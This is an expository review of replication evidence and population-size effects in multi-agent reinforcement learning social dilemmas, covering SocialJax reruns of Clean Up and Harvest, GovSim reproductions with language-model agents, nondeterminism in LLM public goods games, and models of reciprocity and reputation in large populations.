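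In the *SocialJax* version, Guo and colleagues let each empty tile produce a coin of either colour with a probability of 0.05 per cent per step, so several coins can lie on the map at once. An agent can leave its partner's coins alone and still have coins of its own to collect. In the two single-coin versions, an agent that leaves its partner's coin alone has to wait until the partner picks it up. A cooperation rate from one version therefore can't confirm or refute a rate from another. Researchers who compare methods in Coins need to run all of them in the same version, as Zhao and colleagues did with LOLA and POLA.

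### Clean Up and Harvest with new code

For the larger games, rerunning the original experiments is often impossible. Guo and colleagues point out that the code behind the results in *Melting Pot 2.0* was never released, including the three learning algorithms used as baselines. Outsiders can get the games and some substitute algorithms from standard libraries, but not the agents whose scores appear in the paper. Clean Up and Harvest have had an open-source implementation since 2019, written by Eugene Vinitsky and several researchers from the original studies. It also provides the games, but does not establish whether the published agents behave as reported.

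*SocialJax* is the most useful new test of the baseline claims. Guo and colleagues rewrote the games and trained seven agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. They used reward exchange to vary how much each agent valued the others' rewards. At a ratio of 0.5, each agent values a point earned by another agent half as much as one it earns itself. This means that each agent keeps 25 per cent of its own reward (s = 0.25) and gives 12.5 per cent to each of the other six.

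| Value of another agent's reward, relative to one's own | Share kept, s | Return in Clean Up | Return in Harvest (open map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 1 | 0 ± 0 | 67 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1,260 ± 87 | 70 ± 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,780 ± 340 | 283 ± 42 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 1,310 ± 410 | 393 ± 21 |
| 1 (common reward) | 0.14 | 970 ± 90 | 420 ± 35 |

Two baseline claims hold up well. Independent learners with individual rewards fail in both games, and they do much better once they have enough of a stake in each other's rewards. They do worse in Clean Up than in the earlier experiments, where ordinary learners still earned a return of 89. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues' version needs at least three cleaners before apples grow. Guo and colleagues also found that the learning curves were almost the same whether agents shared one network or had separate ones.

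The best amount of sharing is less certain. Jaques and colleagues had tested the same kind of reward with five agents and found that a ratio of 0.85 worked best in both games. Guo and colleagues' results agree reasonably well in Harvest, where returns were highest at ratios of 0.75 and 1. In Clean Up, returns were highest at 0.5, and the fully common reward earned little more than half as much. However, the spreads at 0.5 and 0.75 overlap, and Guo and colleagues do not state how many seeds the spreads are based on. The evidence for keeping some individual reward in Clean Up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

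Another of their tests shows that results can depend heavily on which formula a method's name refers to. It used the form of social value orientation that penalizes departures from a target angle. In Harvest on the open map, agents with a target of 45 degrees, or equal concern, earned 68, while agents with a selfish target of 0 degrees earned 80. With a common reward, which also gives everyone equal weight, agents earned 420. This is probably because the penalty depends on the balance of rewards and not on their total. If all seven agents strip the trees equally fast, their rewards are equal and none of them is penalized.

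At 90 degrees, the altruistic extreme, returns rose to 255 in Harvest and 1,411 in Clean Up. This comparison favours that setting, because Guo and colleagues chose the penalty strength at 90 degrees and kept it for all the other angles. A fairer test would tune the strength separately for each angle.

*SocialJax* does not test the two best-known altered rewards, inequity aversion and social influence. The nearest test of social influence is *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a thesis from Utrecht University. It combines two kinds of intrinsic reward, which an agent gets for something other than its score in the game. Curiosity rewards an agent for encountering what it could not predict, and empowerment rewards it for having an effect on its surroundings. The experiments compared several types of agent in Clean Up and Harvest, with and without these rewards, and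 found no conclusive evidence that the rewards made a significant difference under PPO. PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all.

The thesis is weak evidence against the influence results for several reasons. It tested a related idea, a new combined reward, rather than the influence reward itself. It also used untuned settings, while Jaques and colleagues had tuned theirs. Its inconclusive result is consistent with either a real effect or no effect. The failure in Harvest is also hard to interpret, because an experiment in which agents do badly with and without an extra reward may be unable to show what the reward can do. In Guo and colleagues' own version of Harvest, PPO agents did well when they shared rewards, so PPO itself is not the obstacle.

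The thesis suggests that intrinsic rewards do not work with every algorithm at default settings. This is useful for someone choosing a method, but it does little to confirm or refute the original finding.

There are very few direct replications of trained agents. The tabular LOLA result has one clear replication, by a team that included an original author. Neither Guo and colleagues nor the Utrecht thesis reran the agents or rebuilt the exact rewards of Hughes and colleagues or Jaques and colleagues. Other attempts may exist in theses or appendices that are hard to find, and failed attempts often go unpublished. The evidence for the most-cited results on altered rewards in Clean Up and Harvest still comes mainly from the original experiments.

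### Language models in a shared commons

Language-model agents are general-purpose text models that researchers give written instructions to play a game. Their dispositions come from earlier training, and their weights don't change as they play. Other groups can therefore repeat an experiment with only the prompts, the game code and access to the models, without training anything. The results can't show whether selfish learners come to cooperate through trial and error, but they do show what happens when several groups check the same claim.

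The claim comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a framework that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents share a resource that lasts only if they limit what they take. Piatti and colleagues reported that only the largest and most powerful models kept the resource from running out, and that agents did better with universalization, or asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

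van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results, including those on model size. They also tested newer models, among them Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computing power. Older models did much better when the limits of the resource were spelled out, while newer models coped better than older ones when the limits were only implied.

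A year later, Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, challenged the claim about size. In their experiments, recent smaller models also sustained the resource, notably a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's output. The original pattern still holds for the models that Piatti and colleagues tested, but it did not mean that cooperation requires a very large model. Those models differed in training as well as size, and the newer small models separated the two.

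Silverio and colleagues also confirmed that the universalization prompt helps, but they question why. In their further tests, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones, which suggests that most of the gain came from the numerical instructions that accompanied the universalization prompt. If they are right, the agents mainly needed to know how much they could safely take, and the moral principle contributed little. Rerunning only the original prompt would have confirmed the improvement without revealing this likely cause.

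### Identical games with different outcomes

Repeating a language-model experiment exactly is harder than it looks. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable next word, so identical prompts should produce identical games.

Repeating a game did not reliably reproduce it in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), even at temperature zero. In the game, each of six players has 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all players lose their remaining money with a known probability. The researchers played ten games under each condition and counted two games as the same only if all six players made the same ten moves. If the models had been fully deterministic, all ten games would have been identical.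 Instead, each set of ten included an average of 5.5 distinct games at temperature zero and 6.6 at the usual temperature of 0.7. The service that ran the models accepted a seed for the random choices but did not guarantee the same text for the same seed.

Averages were much more stable than individual games. When Huynh and colleagues reran the original prompt, the average contribution changed by at most 0.4 units out of 40 for four of the five models. They also asked the models extra questions during the rerun, but in separate calls that were not part of the game.

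The fifth model, Grok 4.20, shows how unreliable results from ten games per condition can be. In the first set of games, it contributed 6.2 units more when the risk of losing everything was 90 per cent than when it was 10 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. In the rerun, the gap was only 1.9 units, which could easily have arisen by chance. At temperature zero, it was back up to 6.1 units, but Huynh and colleagues did not treat it as a stable response to risk.

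Small changes in wording could matter more than randomness. The original prompt included two hints that players might split the target equally. With the hints, groups of Qwen3-235B agents reached the target in none of 30 games, mostly because nearly all the agents stopped contributing in the last round. Without the hints, they reached it in all 30, but their expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 units each because they contributed far more than necessary. Someone who removed the hints while tidying the prompt could therefore have reported the opposite success rate, and would have needed to check the payoffs to see that the agents were worse off.

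## Why should the number of agents matter?

Almost all the trained agents described so far learned in groups of two, five or seven. There are at least four reasons to expect a group of a hundred to behave differently. A larger group can weaken each agent's incentive to cooperate, make repeat meetings rarer, make it harder to tell which agent earned a reward, and increase the number of agents changing their behavior at once. The strength of each effect depends on what researchers hold fixed when they add agents.

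### Diluted incentives

In a public goods game, each of N players decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes one unit therefore gets r/N back, which economists call the marginal per capita return. When r is between 1 and N, each player gets back less than one unit for each unit they contribute, yet everyone is better off if all contribute than if no one does.

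With r = 3, a player gets back 0.75 of each unit they contribute in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 100. The net loss from contributing one unit therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.97. Yet if everyone contributes one unit, each player gets 3 back in either group.

The same thing happens in Harvest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that eats an apple keeps the whole benefit, while all agents share the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose eating one apple now leaves the group with three fewer apples later. In a group of two, the agent's share of that loss is 1.5 apples, so it does better to wait, but in a group of seven its share is only 0.43, so it does better to eat.

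If the designer holds the return per unit fixed instead, the dilution disappears. A return of 0.5 requires r = 2 with 4 players and r = 20 with 40. Players in both groups then lose 0.5 on each unit they contribute, but if everyone contributes one unit, each player gets back 20 units in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) made this comparison with human players, 62 in the four-player condition and 66 in the forty-player one. The larger groups contributed more. In the N-person Prisoner's Dilemma, the same study found that cooperation fell as groups grew. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) argues that findings on group size may conflict because the marginal return varies with N differently across games.

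### Rarer repeat meetings

Tit-for-tat works because a partner can return a favour or a slight the next time the two meet. If N agents pair up at random in every round, the chance that an agent meets the same partner again in the next round is 1/(N − 1).

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, and that the partner will copy this move at their next meeting. Cooperating now costs c and brings b later. With a discount factor γ per round, one point at that next meeting has a present value of:

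γ / (γ + (1 − γ)(N − 1))

Cooperation pays if this value exceeds c/b. The table gives it for γ = 0.99.

| Population size, N | Chance of meeting the same partner next round | Present value of one point at the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09 |

Reciprocity stops being advantageous at about 100 agents if b is twice c, and at about 400 if b is five times c. Both figures assume that every agent recognises every other agent and remembers that agent's last move, which becomes less plausible as the population grows. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues note in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025) that reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many participants who are mostly anonymous to one another.

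In Clean Up and Harvest, the agents meet constantly, but they can't direct a response at one individual by withholding cooperation. An agent that stops cleaning because another has stopped also punishes everyone who is still cleaning, and in a large group it may not be able to tell who stopped first. Fines help because an agent can impose them on a specific individual.

### Harder credit assignment

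Reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, can restore a diluted incentive. However, the agent's own actions then account for less of the reward it learns from. Let w be the value an agent places on a point earned by another agent, relative to a point it earns itself. The share it keeps is:

s = 1 / (1 + w(N − 1))

In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, the ratio w = 0.5 gave the highest return. At that ratio, an agent keeps 25 per cent of its own reward with seven agents and about 2 per cent with a hundred. If a researcher instead fixes the share at 25 per cent, the ratio falls from 0.5 with seven agents to 0.03 with a hundred, and the agents become almost selfish. A paper that reports "the same reward sharing" at two population sizes has to specify whether the ratio or the share stayed the same.

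The amount of sharing a dilemma requires also depends on N. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up one unit of reward, of which it would have kept a fraction s, and everyone receives r/N. After rewards are shared, the contributor's reward changes by r/N − s, so it gains by contributing only if s is below r/N. With r = 3, agents can keep almost three quarters of their reward in a group of 4 but less than 3 per cent in a group of 100. Agents in the larger group must share nearly everything because there are so many others to share with, but the required ratio w rises only from 0.11 to 0.33, and it never exceeds 1/r however large the group becomes.

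This pattern is not universal. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, found that similar-looking games can differ greatly in how the required sharing changes with the number of players. The required sharing depends on who affects whom and which transfers the rules permit. For example, in a ring of N agents, each can give up 1 unit of reward to give its right-hand neighbour 2. If each agent divides what it shares equally among all the others, it must keep less than 2/(N + 1) of its reward, which is 40 per cent at N = 4 and 2 per cent at N = 100. If each agent shares only with the neighbour that helps it, passing on slightly more than a third of its reward is enough at any N.

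Even when the incentive is right, learning from a shared reward gets harder as the group grows. If w = 0.5 and all agents' returns vary independently and by similar amounts, then in a group of seven the other agents together contribute 1.5 times as much variance to an agent's reward as its own return does. In a group of a hundred, they contribute about 25 times as much. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how this slows learning in PPO and similar algorithms, by adding noise to their estimates of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

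For a team with a common reward, *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of an agent's gradient estimate into two parts:

variance ≈ (noise from its own exploration) + (N − 1) × (noise from each other agent)

If the two kinds of noise are equal, going from 7 agents to 100 multiplies the variance by about 14, and the batch must grow by the same factor to keep the error constant. In *SocialJax*, that would mean about 3,700 parallel games instead of 256. If the budget stayed at 300 million steps, the agents would get about 80 rounds of learning instead of 1,170.

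Some tasks get much harder as agents are added. If a team scores only when every agent picks the right one of two actions, agents choosing at random succeed on average once in 128 attempts with 7 agents and once in about a million with 20. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) proves that, in a simple cooperative game with two actions, the chance that a learning step points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient also falls in that game, so low variance does not guarantee that agents are learning well.

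### More agents changing at once

An independent learner's environment shifts whenever another agent learns. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of changing its behaviour noticeably between two updates. The environment then shifts 10 per cent of the time with one other agent, 47 per cent of the time with 6, and almost always with 99.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied how the number of players affects learning. They generated games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and calculated the parameter values at which learning settles at a fixed point. The region of these values shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity, and cycles or chaos become the norm. Social dilemmas aren't random games, though, and their regular structure may make learning more stable.

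A larger group can also make an agent's surroundings steadier. If an agent's reward depends only on the average behaviour of the others, and they change independently, that average fluctuates about a quarter as much with 99 others as with 6. But when every agent learns at the same time that the apples are running out, they all change in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel out.

### "More agents" is not one experiment

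Adding agents always changes something else, and the designer chooses what.

| Kept the same as N grows | What changes instead |
|---|---|
| Multiplier r | The return on each unit contributed falls |
| Return on each unit contributed | The gain from full cooperation grows |
| Value of another agent's reward relative to one's own | The share each agent keeps falls |
| Share each agent keeps | The value it places on each other agent's reward falls |
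| Number of meetings per agent | Meetings with any one partner become rarer |
| Meetings with each partner | Each agent plays more games in total |
| Batch size | Updates become noisier, at least with a common reward |

Two researchers could both increase the number of agents from 7 to 100, make different choices from this table, and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Willis and colleagues made such a choice in their 2025 experiments. In standard Clean Up, pollution builds up faster than a single agent can remove it, so a small group faces a different and perhaps impossible game. They therefore multiplied the growth rates of both apples and pollution by n/7 for n players. Removing one piece of waste then produces more apples in a larger group, but more agents share them, so each agent's gain stays roughly constant. Because this scaling removes most of the dilution,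 results from the scaled game provide little evidence about dilution's effects.

### A model in which size can help

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) describe a population without most of these difficulties. Agents play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b regardless of population size. At each learning step, every agent plays an infinitely long game with every other, so repeat meetings do not become rarer as the population grows. The agents also receive exact gradients, so credit assignment adds no noise. However, a larger population still has more agents changing their strategies at once.

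A strategy is described by two probabilities: reciprocity, p, is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Always-defect has p = q = 0, tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q between 0 and 1. The model keeps both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so no agent is perfectly predictable.

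The difference d = p − q is the degree of reciprocity. It measures how much an agent's behaviour depends on what its partner just did, and it is zero for both always-defect and always-cooperate. Write x₁ and x₂ for the long-run shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and d₂ more often after a cooperative move, so:

x₂ = q₂ + d₂ · x₁

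Agent 1's average payoff per round is then:

V₁ = b · x₂ − c · x₁ = b · q₂ + (b · d₂ − c) · x₁

Raising x₁ increases agent 1's payoff only if b · d₂ > c, that is, if d₂ > c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, a partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 has d = 0.8 and returns 1.6 points for each point given up by cooperating. A partner with p = 0.6 and q = 0.3 returns only 0.6 points, and one that always cooperates returns nothing extra. The one-third threshold in the earlier LOLA example follows from the same rule with b = 3 and c = 1.

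Raising either p or q makes an agent cooperate more, so against any one partner both rise or both fall, but at different speeds. An agent uses p only after its partner cooperates and q only after its partner defects, so the gradient for p is proportional to how often the partner cooperates, and the gradient for q is proportional to how often it defects.

In the main simulation, 2,500 agents start with random values of p and q, and c/b is one half. Only about one agent in eight starts with a degree of reciprocity above the threshold, so cooperating loses points on average, and every agent starts to lower both p and q. Forgiveness soon falls to its minimum throughout the population.

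How much reciprocity remains after cooperation collapses depends on how fast the agents learn. The agents all have a learning rate of 0.2 in one version and rates between 0.01 and 0.39 in the other. Fast learners lower both their reciprocity (p) and their forgiveness (q) early, while many partners still cooperate. Slow learners have barely changed either by the time defection has spread, and after that their partners rarely cooperate, so p rarely affects what they do. In a population of pure defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that starts lowering them at that point can take q from 0.5 to its minimum in 100 steps while p falls by only about 0.0005.

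Both populations thus reach a state in which no agent forgives, but they then diverge. Agents with equal rates are more reciprocal on average, but the most reciprocal agents are in the population with varied rates. These few matter because two highly reciprocal agents, once they cooperate, keep doing so for a long time. In the gradient of an agent with d = 0.9, a partner that also has d = 0.9 gets about 28 times the weight of one with d = 0. The most reciprocal agents therefore reinforce each other's reciprocity, and once there are enough of them, the other agents also benefit from cooperating.

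The population ends in permanent defection, with payoffs close to zero, when rates are equal. With varied rates, it moves to generous tit-for-tat and earns nearly as much as a population that always cooperates. At c/b = 0.5, the generous tit-for-tat agents forgive about half of all defections. Their degree of reciprocity is then exactly c/b, so a partner earns the same whatever it does.

To find out when variation in learning rates matters, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the rates once forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they switched it to equal, sufficiently low rates, while one that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after they switched it to varied ones. The variation mattered during the collapse, when it preserved reciprocity. They also proved conditions under which a population without forgiveness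 must end in defection or in tit-for-tat. However, the tit-for-tat result holds only if forgiveness stays at its minimum, which it does not in the full model, so the evidence for the cooperative outcome comes from simulation.

Population size affects how predictable the outcome is. The researchers ran 25 populations for each combination of benefit, variation in learning rates and size. With 10 agents, the results were mixed across much of the range. With 1,000, nearly every combination produced the same result in all 25 populations, either cooperation or defection. This is an effect of sampling. Suppose that 5 per cent of agents start out both slow to learn and highly reciprocal. A population of 10 has a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them, while a population of 1,000 will almost certainly contain between 30 and 70.

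Wolfe and Plotkin list larger populations among the conditions that favour cooperation, but this holds only when the benefit is large enough and the learning rates vary enough. Otherwise, a population of 1,000 defects as reliably as a smaller one.

A further test gives better evidence that a population can succeed where a pair fails. The researchers gave all agents the same learning rate but added a little random noise to each update. A population of these agents moved close to generous tit-for-tat, but of 1,000 isolated pairs, 98.9 per cent had fallen below 5 per cent cooperation by step 1,240.

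### When agents meet one at a time

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, had already found that selfish learners can do better in a population than in pairs. Their agents play one partner at a time and learn from that game alone before moving on. The researchers varied only the size of the subpopulation from which each agent drew its partners. They kept the total at 1,000 agents, so payoffs were always averaged over the same number of agents.

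In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, agents in fixed pairs mostly learned to defect and ended with an average payoff only slightly above 1. When agents played partners chosen at random from the whole population, the average payoff first fell and then climbed to 3, the maximum. Defection spread at first, but some reciprocators remained, and every defector eventually met some of them and learned that it earned more by cooperating with them. In a fixed pair, a defector whose partner also defects never learns this.

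Rarer repeat meetings need not weaken reciprocity in this model. Reciprocity needs repetition within a game, and each encounter lasts about 10,000 rounds, so partners have plenty of time to respond to each other even if they never meet again. Merrill and McAvoy (2025) report in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games* that earlier Q-learning studies with random partners found widespread defection. They suggest that single-round games may be one reason, along with the learning algorithm and too little training. Their own agents play for many steps per encounter and earn much more on average with random partners than in self-play.

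Random partners don't help in every game. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to end up together but prefer different places. Fixed pairs quickly settle on one player's preference and come close to the best average payoff, while agents with changing partners struggle to coordinate. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, subpopulations of only slightly more than two agents may fail, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple threshold for success.

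McAvoy and colleagues' agents all have the same learning rate and still cooperate, while Wolfe and Plotkin's agents with equal rates defect. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to McAvoy and colleagues' agents learning from brief random encounters, whereas their own learn from the whole population at once. This may not be the full explanation, because McAvoy and colleagues also calculated what happens in an infinite population where each strategy moves in the average direction over all possible partners, and the payoff still rose to nearly 3. The two studies also differ in payoffs and starting strategies, so settling the matter would take a comparison that changed only the timing of the updates. Joshua Plotkin co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence.

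### Conditions for cooperation at different scales

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked when cooperation is stable, meaning that agents that already cooperate will not learn to stop. They derived a condition for each of several settings and checked it in simulations of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action. As before, γ is the discount factor.

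| Setting | Condition for stable cooperation |
|---|---|
| Two agents who meet repeatedly | γ > c/(b − c) |
| A population with reputations | γ × (chance of knowing the partner's reputation) > c/b |
| Groups of k sharing an environment that can degrade | k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) |

The condition for two agents applies to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Tit-for-tat is not stable in this analysis. Its degree of reciprocity is 1, so when the future matters enough, its partner does best by always cooperating and therefore stops reciprocating.

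The condition for groups comes from a public goods game in which contributions are multiplied by r_A in good times and r_B in bad times. If one of k members defects in good times, bad times follow with probability 1/k, and they last one round if everyone then cooperates. For each unit it contributes, a cooperator gets back r_A/k and avoids an expected future loss of γ(r_A − r_B)/k. An agent does better by cooperating if these add up to more than 1, which is the condition in the table. Both terms shrink as the group grows, because each agent gets a smaller share of the multiplied contributions and has less influence on the environment.

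With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is 4.4, so cooperation is stable in groups of up to four. The condition does not depend on the size of the population, which was 105 agents in the simulation, so the population can grow indefinitely without weakening this incentive, provided the groups stay small. Reputation can also sustain cooperation in a population of any size, but only if agents know enough about one another. If b is five times c and γ is close to 1, they need to know their partner's reputation at least a fifth of the time.

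Even when cooperation is stable, agents that start from defection may never reach it. In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, random variation in the sampled games helped agents escape defection, and smaller batches helped more because they were noisier. This conflicts with the advice to enlarge the batch as agents are added. A larger batch gives a team with a common reward a more accurate gradient, but it can keep selfish learners in defection for longer. A researcher who changes population size and batch size together can't tell which caused a change in cooperation.

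### What the models leave out

None of the models by Wolfe and Plotkin, McAvoy and colleagues, or Geng and colleagues involves neural networks that learn from images. The agents in these models choose between cooperating and defecting, whereas in Clean Up they must first discover that cleaning makes apples grow. A strategy in Wolfe and Plotkin's model is two numbers, and results that are reliable with small tables can fail with neural networks, as happened with LOLA. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents also have exact information about how the whole population would respond to a small change in strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin say they do not know whether agents that learned from only a sample of opponents would end up cooperating or defecting.

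Initial diversity is probably the hardest assumption to carry over. Varied learning rates preserve high reciprocity but cannot create it. McAvoy and colleagues likewise note that a population of only defectors would never escape defection. A newly initialised neural network tends to act almost at random whatever it observes, so its degree of reciprocity is close to zero. A thousand such networks would differ far less than a thousand strategies drawn at random. With parameter sharing, they would all have the same policy and learning rate. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population sharing a single strategy never reaches generous tit-for-tat, however many agents it has, if its degree of reciprocity is below c/b and its learning rate is not too high.

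## What happened when researchers increased the population?

Experiments that varied the number of agents have given mixed results. Larger groups cooperated less when agents had to learn about one another through gossip, and one agent that shapes its partners' learning helped a group of five less than a group of three. On a grid where each agent plays only its four neighbours, adding 1,600 agents made almost no difference. In a bargaining game, thousands of agents reached agreement about as fast as ten did if they could change partners. The results differ partly because the researchers held different things fixed as they added agents.

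### Learned reputations among 10, 30 and 60 agents

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can learn a reputation system from scratch. Their method, COOPER, gives each agent a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. At each step, an agent does three things:

1. It combines its own scores with those of its neighbours in a fixed social network, which plays the role of gossip.
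2. It decides whether to cooperate with its current partner, given the scores.
3. It updates its score for that partner, based on their last two games together.

Each agent has its own neural networks and learns all three steps from its own game rewards. In the main test, the donation game, an agent that cooperates loses 0.3 and its partner gains 0.5. All scores reset to zero at the start of each episode.

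Song and colleagues trained populations of 10, 30 and 60 agents, with longer episodes for larger populations so that each pair would still meet about five times per episode. If all N agents pair up at random at every step, each pair meets an average of T/(N − 1) times in an episode of T steps. The cooperation figures below are for a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many links and most have few.

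| Agents, N | Steps per episode | Meetings per pair in an episode | Meetings per pair if episodes had stayed at 50 steps | Episodes in 30,000 steps | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 600 | 0.726 |
| 30 | 150 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 200 | 0.398 |
| 60 | 300 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.336 |

The longer episodes were necessary for a fair test. With 60 agents and 50 steps, about 43 per cent of pairs would never have met in an episode, and only about a fifth would have met twice, so the two-game memory would mostly have been empty.

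Averaged over six runs, COOPER cooperated more than its baselines at every population size. But its cooperation rate fell by more than half as the population grew from 10 to 60 agents. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because gossip travels more slowly in a larger network. Two agents are on average about 1.6 links apart in the network of 10, 2.5 in the network of 30, and 3 in the network of 60.

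Unfinished training could also explain the drop. Song and colleagues compared the populations after the same number of steps, so the larger populations, which had longer episodes, completed fewer of them. In their published algorithm, agents update their neural networks once per episode. If the 30,000 steps are steps of the game, agents made 600 updates in the 10-agent population and only 100 in the 60-agent population. Both explanations predict a larger drop from 10 to 30 agents than from 30 to 60, so the three averages aren't enough to distinguish them. Training every population until its cooperation rate levelled off would show how much of the gap is permanent. Repeating the comparison on a fully connected network, where every agent is one link from every other, would remove the gossip delay.

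The agents' starting scores also affected cooperation. When Song and colleagues started the scores of 10 agents at 1 instead of 0, cooperation fell from 0.726 to 0.38, about as far as it fell when they tripled the population. Random starting scores gave 0.48, and starting at −1 gave 0.56.

It is also unclear how stable the learned behaviour is. In a fully connected group of 10, agents learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting. An agent cooperates and lowers its score for its partner by about 1, then defects at their next meeting and raises the score again. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium because a partner that defects once out of turn gains nothing. But under their simplified rule, an agent's score for its partner depends only on the agent's own moves, so it would keep cooperating every other time with a partner that always defects. That partner would average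 0.25 per game, while two alternating agents average 0.1 each. Retraining one agent against the others would show whether the actual networks can be exploited this way.

### Reputations that everyone can see

Much larger populations can cooperate when reputations don't have to spread by gossip. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners that play single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. A central system labels each agent good or bad after every game, and both players see both labels.

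The outcome depended on the rule for assigning labels. Under Stern Judging, an agent earns a good label by cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a bad label otherwise. Under Simple Standing, only defecting against a good partner earns a bad label. Both rules led to cooperation, but Image Scoring, which labels every cooperator good and every defector bad, led to mutual defection. Under the first two rules, cooperation spread quickly once enough agents had learned to treat good and bad partners differently. Cooperation in Wolfe and Plotkin's model similarly required a core of reciprocators.

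The success with 500 agents only weakly supports Song and colleagues' view that slow gossip held back their larger populations, because the two experiments also differ in their games and learning methods, and Chiva Gil did not vary the population size.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed information about identity while keeping group size constant. In the experiment, 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. In half the episodes, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the other half, the other players looked alike and each person saw only their own contribution. People cleaned much more when they were identifiable, and their groups earned more.

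The researchers then trained artificial agents with a motive to protect their reputation. Each agent's reward was its payoff from the game plus this term:

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling behind the group was about 15 times the penalty for doing more than one's share. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to what agents could observe about others' contributions, and the agents cleaned less and earned less, as the people had. When individuals were identifiable, both people and agents shared the work by taking turns in the river.

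This matters for larger populations because recognising others gets harder as their number grows. But the noise may also have weakened the agents' motive to clean, since the reputation term is calculated from the same information. The researchers tested 24 groups per condition, but they drew all 24 from one population of 120 agents that had trained together. Their very small p-values therefore describe differences between groups and don't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

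### One shaping agent in a larger group

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended SHAPER, in which an agent learns to influence how its partner learns, from two players to three, four and five. In their main experiment, one SHAPER agent played with naive learners in four games, with five seeds:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, where every cooperator adds 2 points to each other player's score and gives up 1 point of its own.
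- Snowdrift, where one player who clears the road is enough for everyone, and those who shovel share the cost.
- The Tragedy of the Commons, where everyone gains 5 points if enough players each pay a cost of 3.
- The Stag Hunt, where a hunt needs about half the group or more, each hunter pays 3, and everyone shares the catch.

With three players, SHAPER did well for itself in every game by exploiting the naive learners, and the group usually did better than a group of only naive learners. With more players, this advantage shrank, and neither SHAPER nor LOLA reliably improved the group's total over naive learning. SHAPER had the most difficulty in the Tragedy of the Commons and the Stag Hunt, where several players must cooperate before anyone benefits.

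The payoffs also changed as players were added, so not all of this is due to the number of players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating still lowers a player's own score by 1 point, but everyone cooperating instead of defecting earns each player 3 points more with three players and 7 more with five. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects while everyone else hunts the stag gains 1 point in a group of three and 1.8 in a group of five, so the temptation to defect grows.

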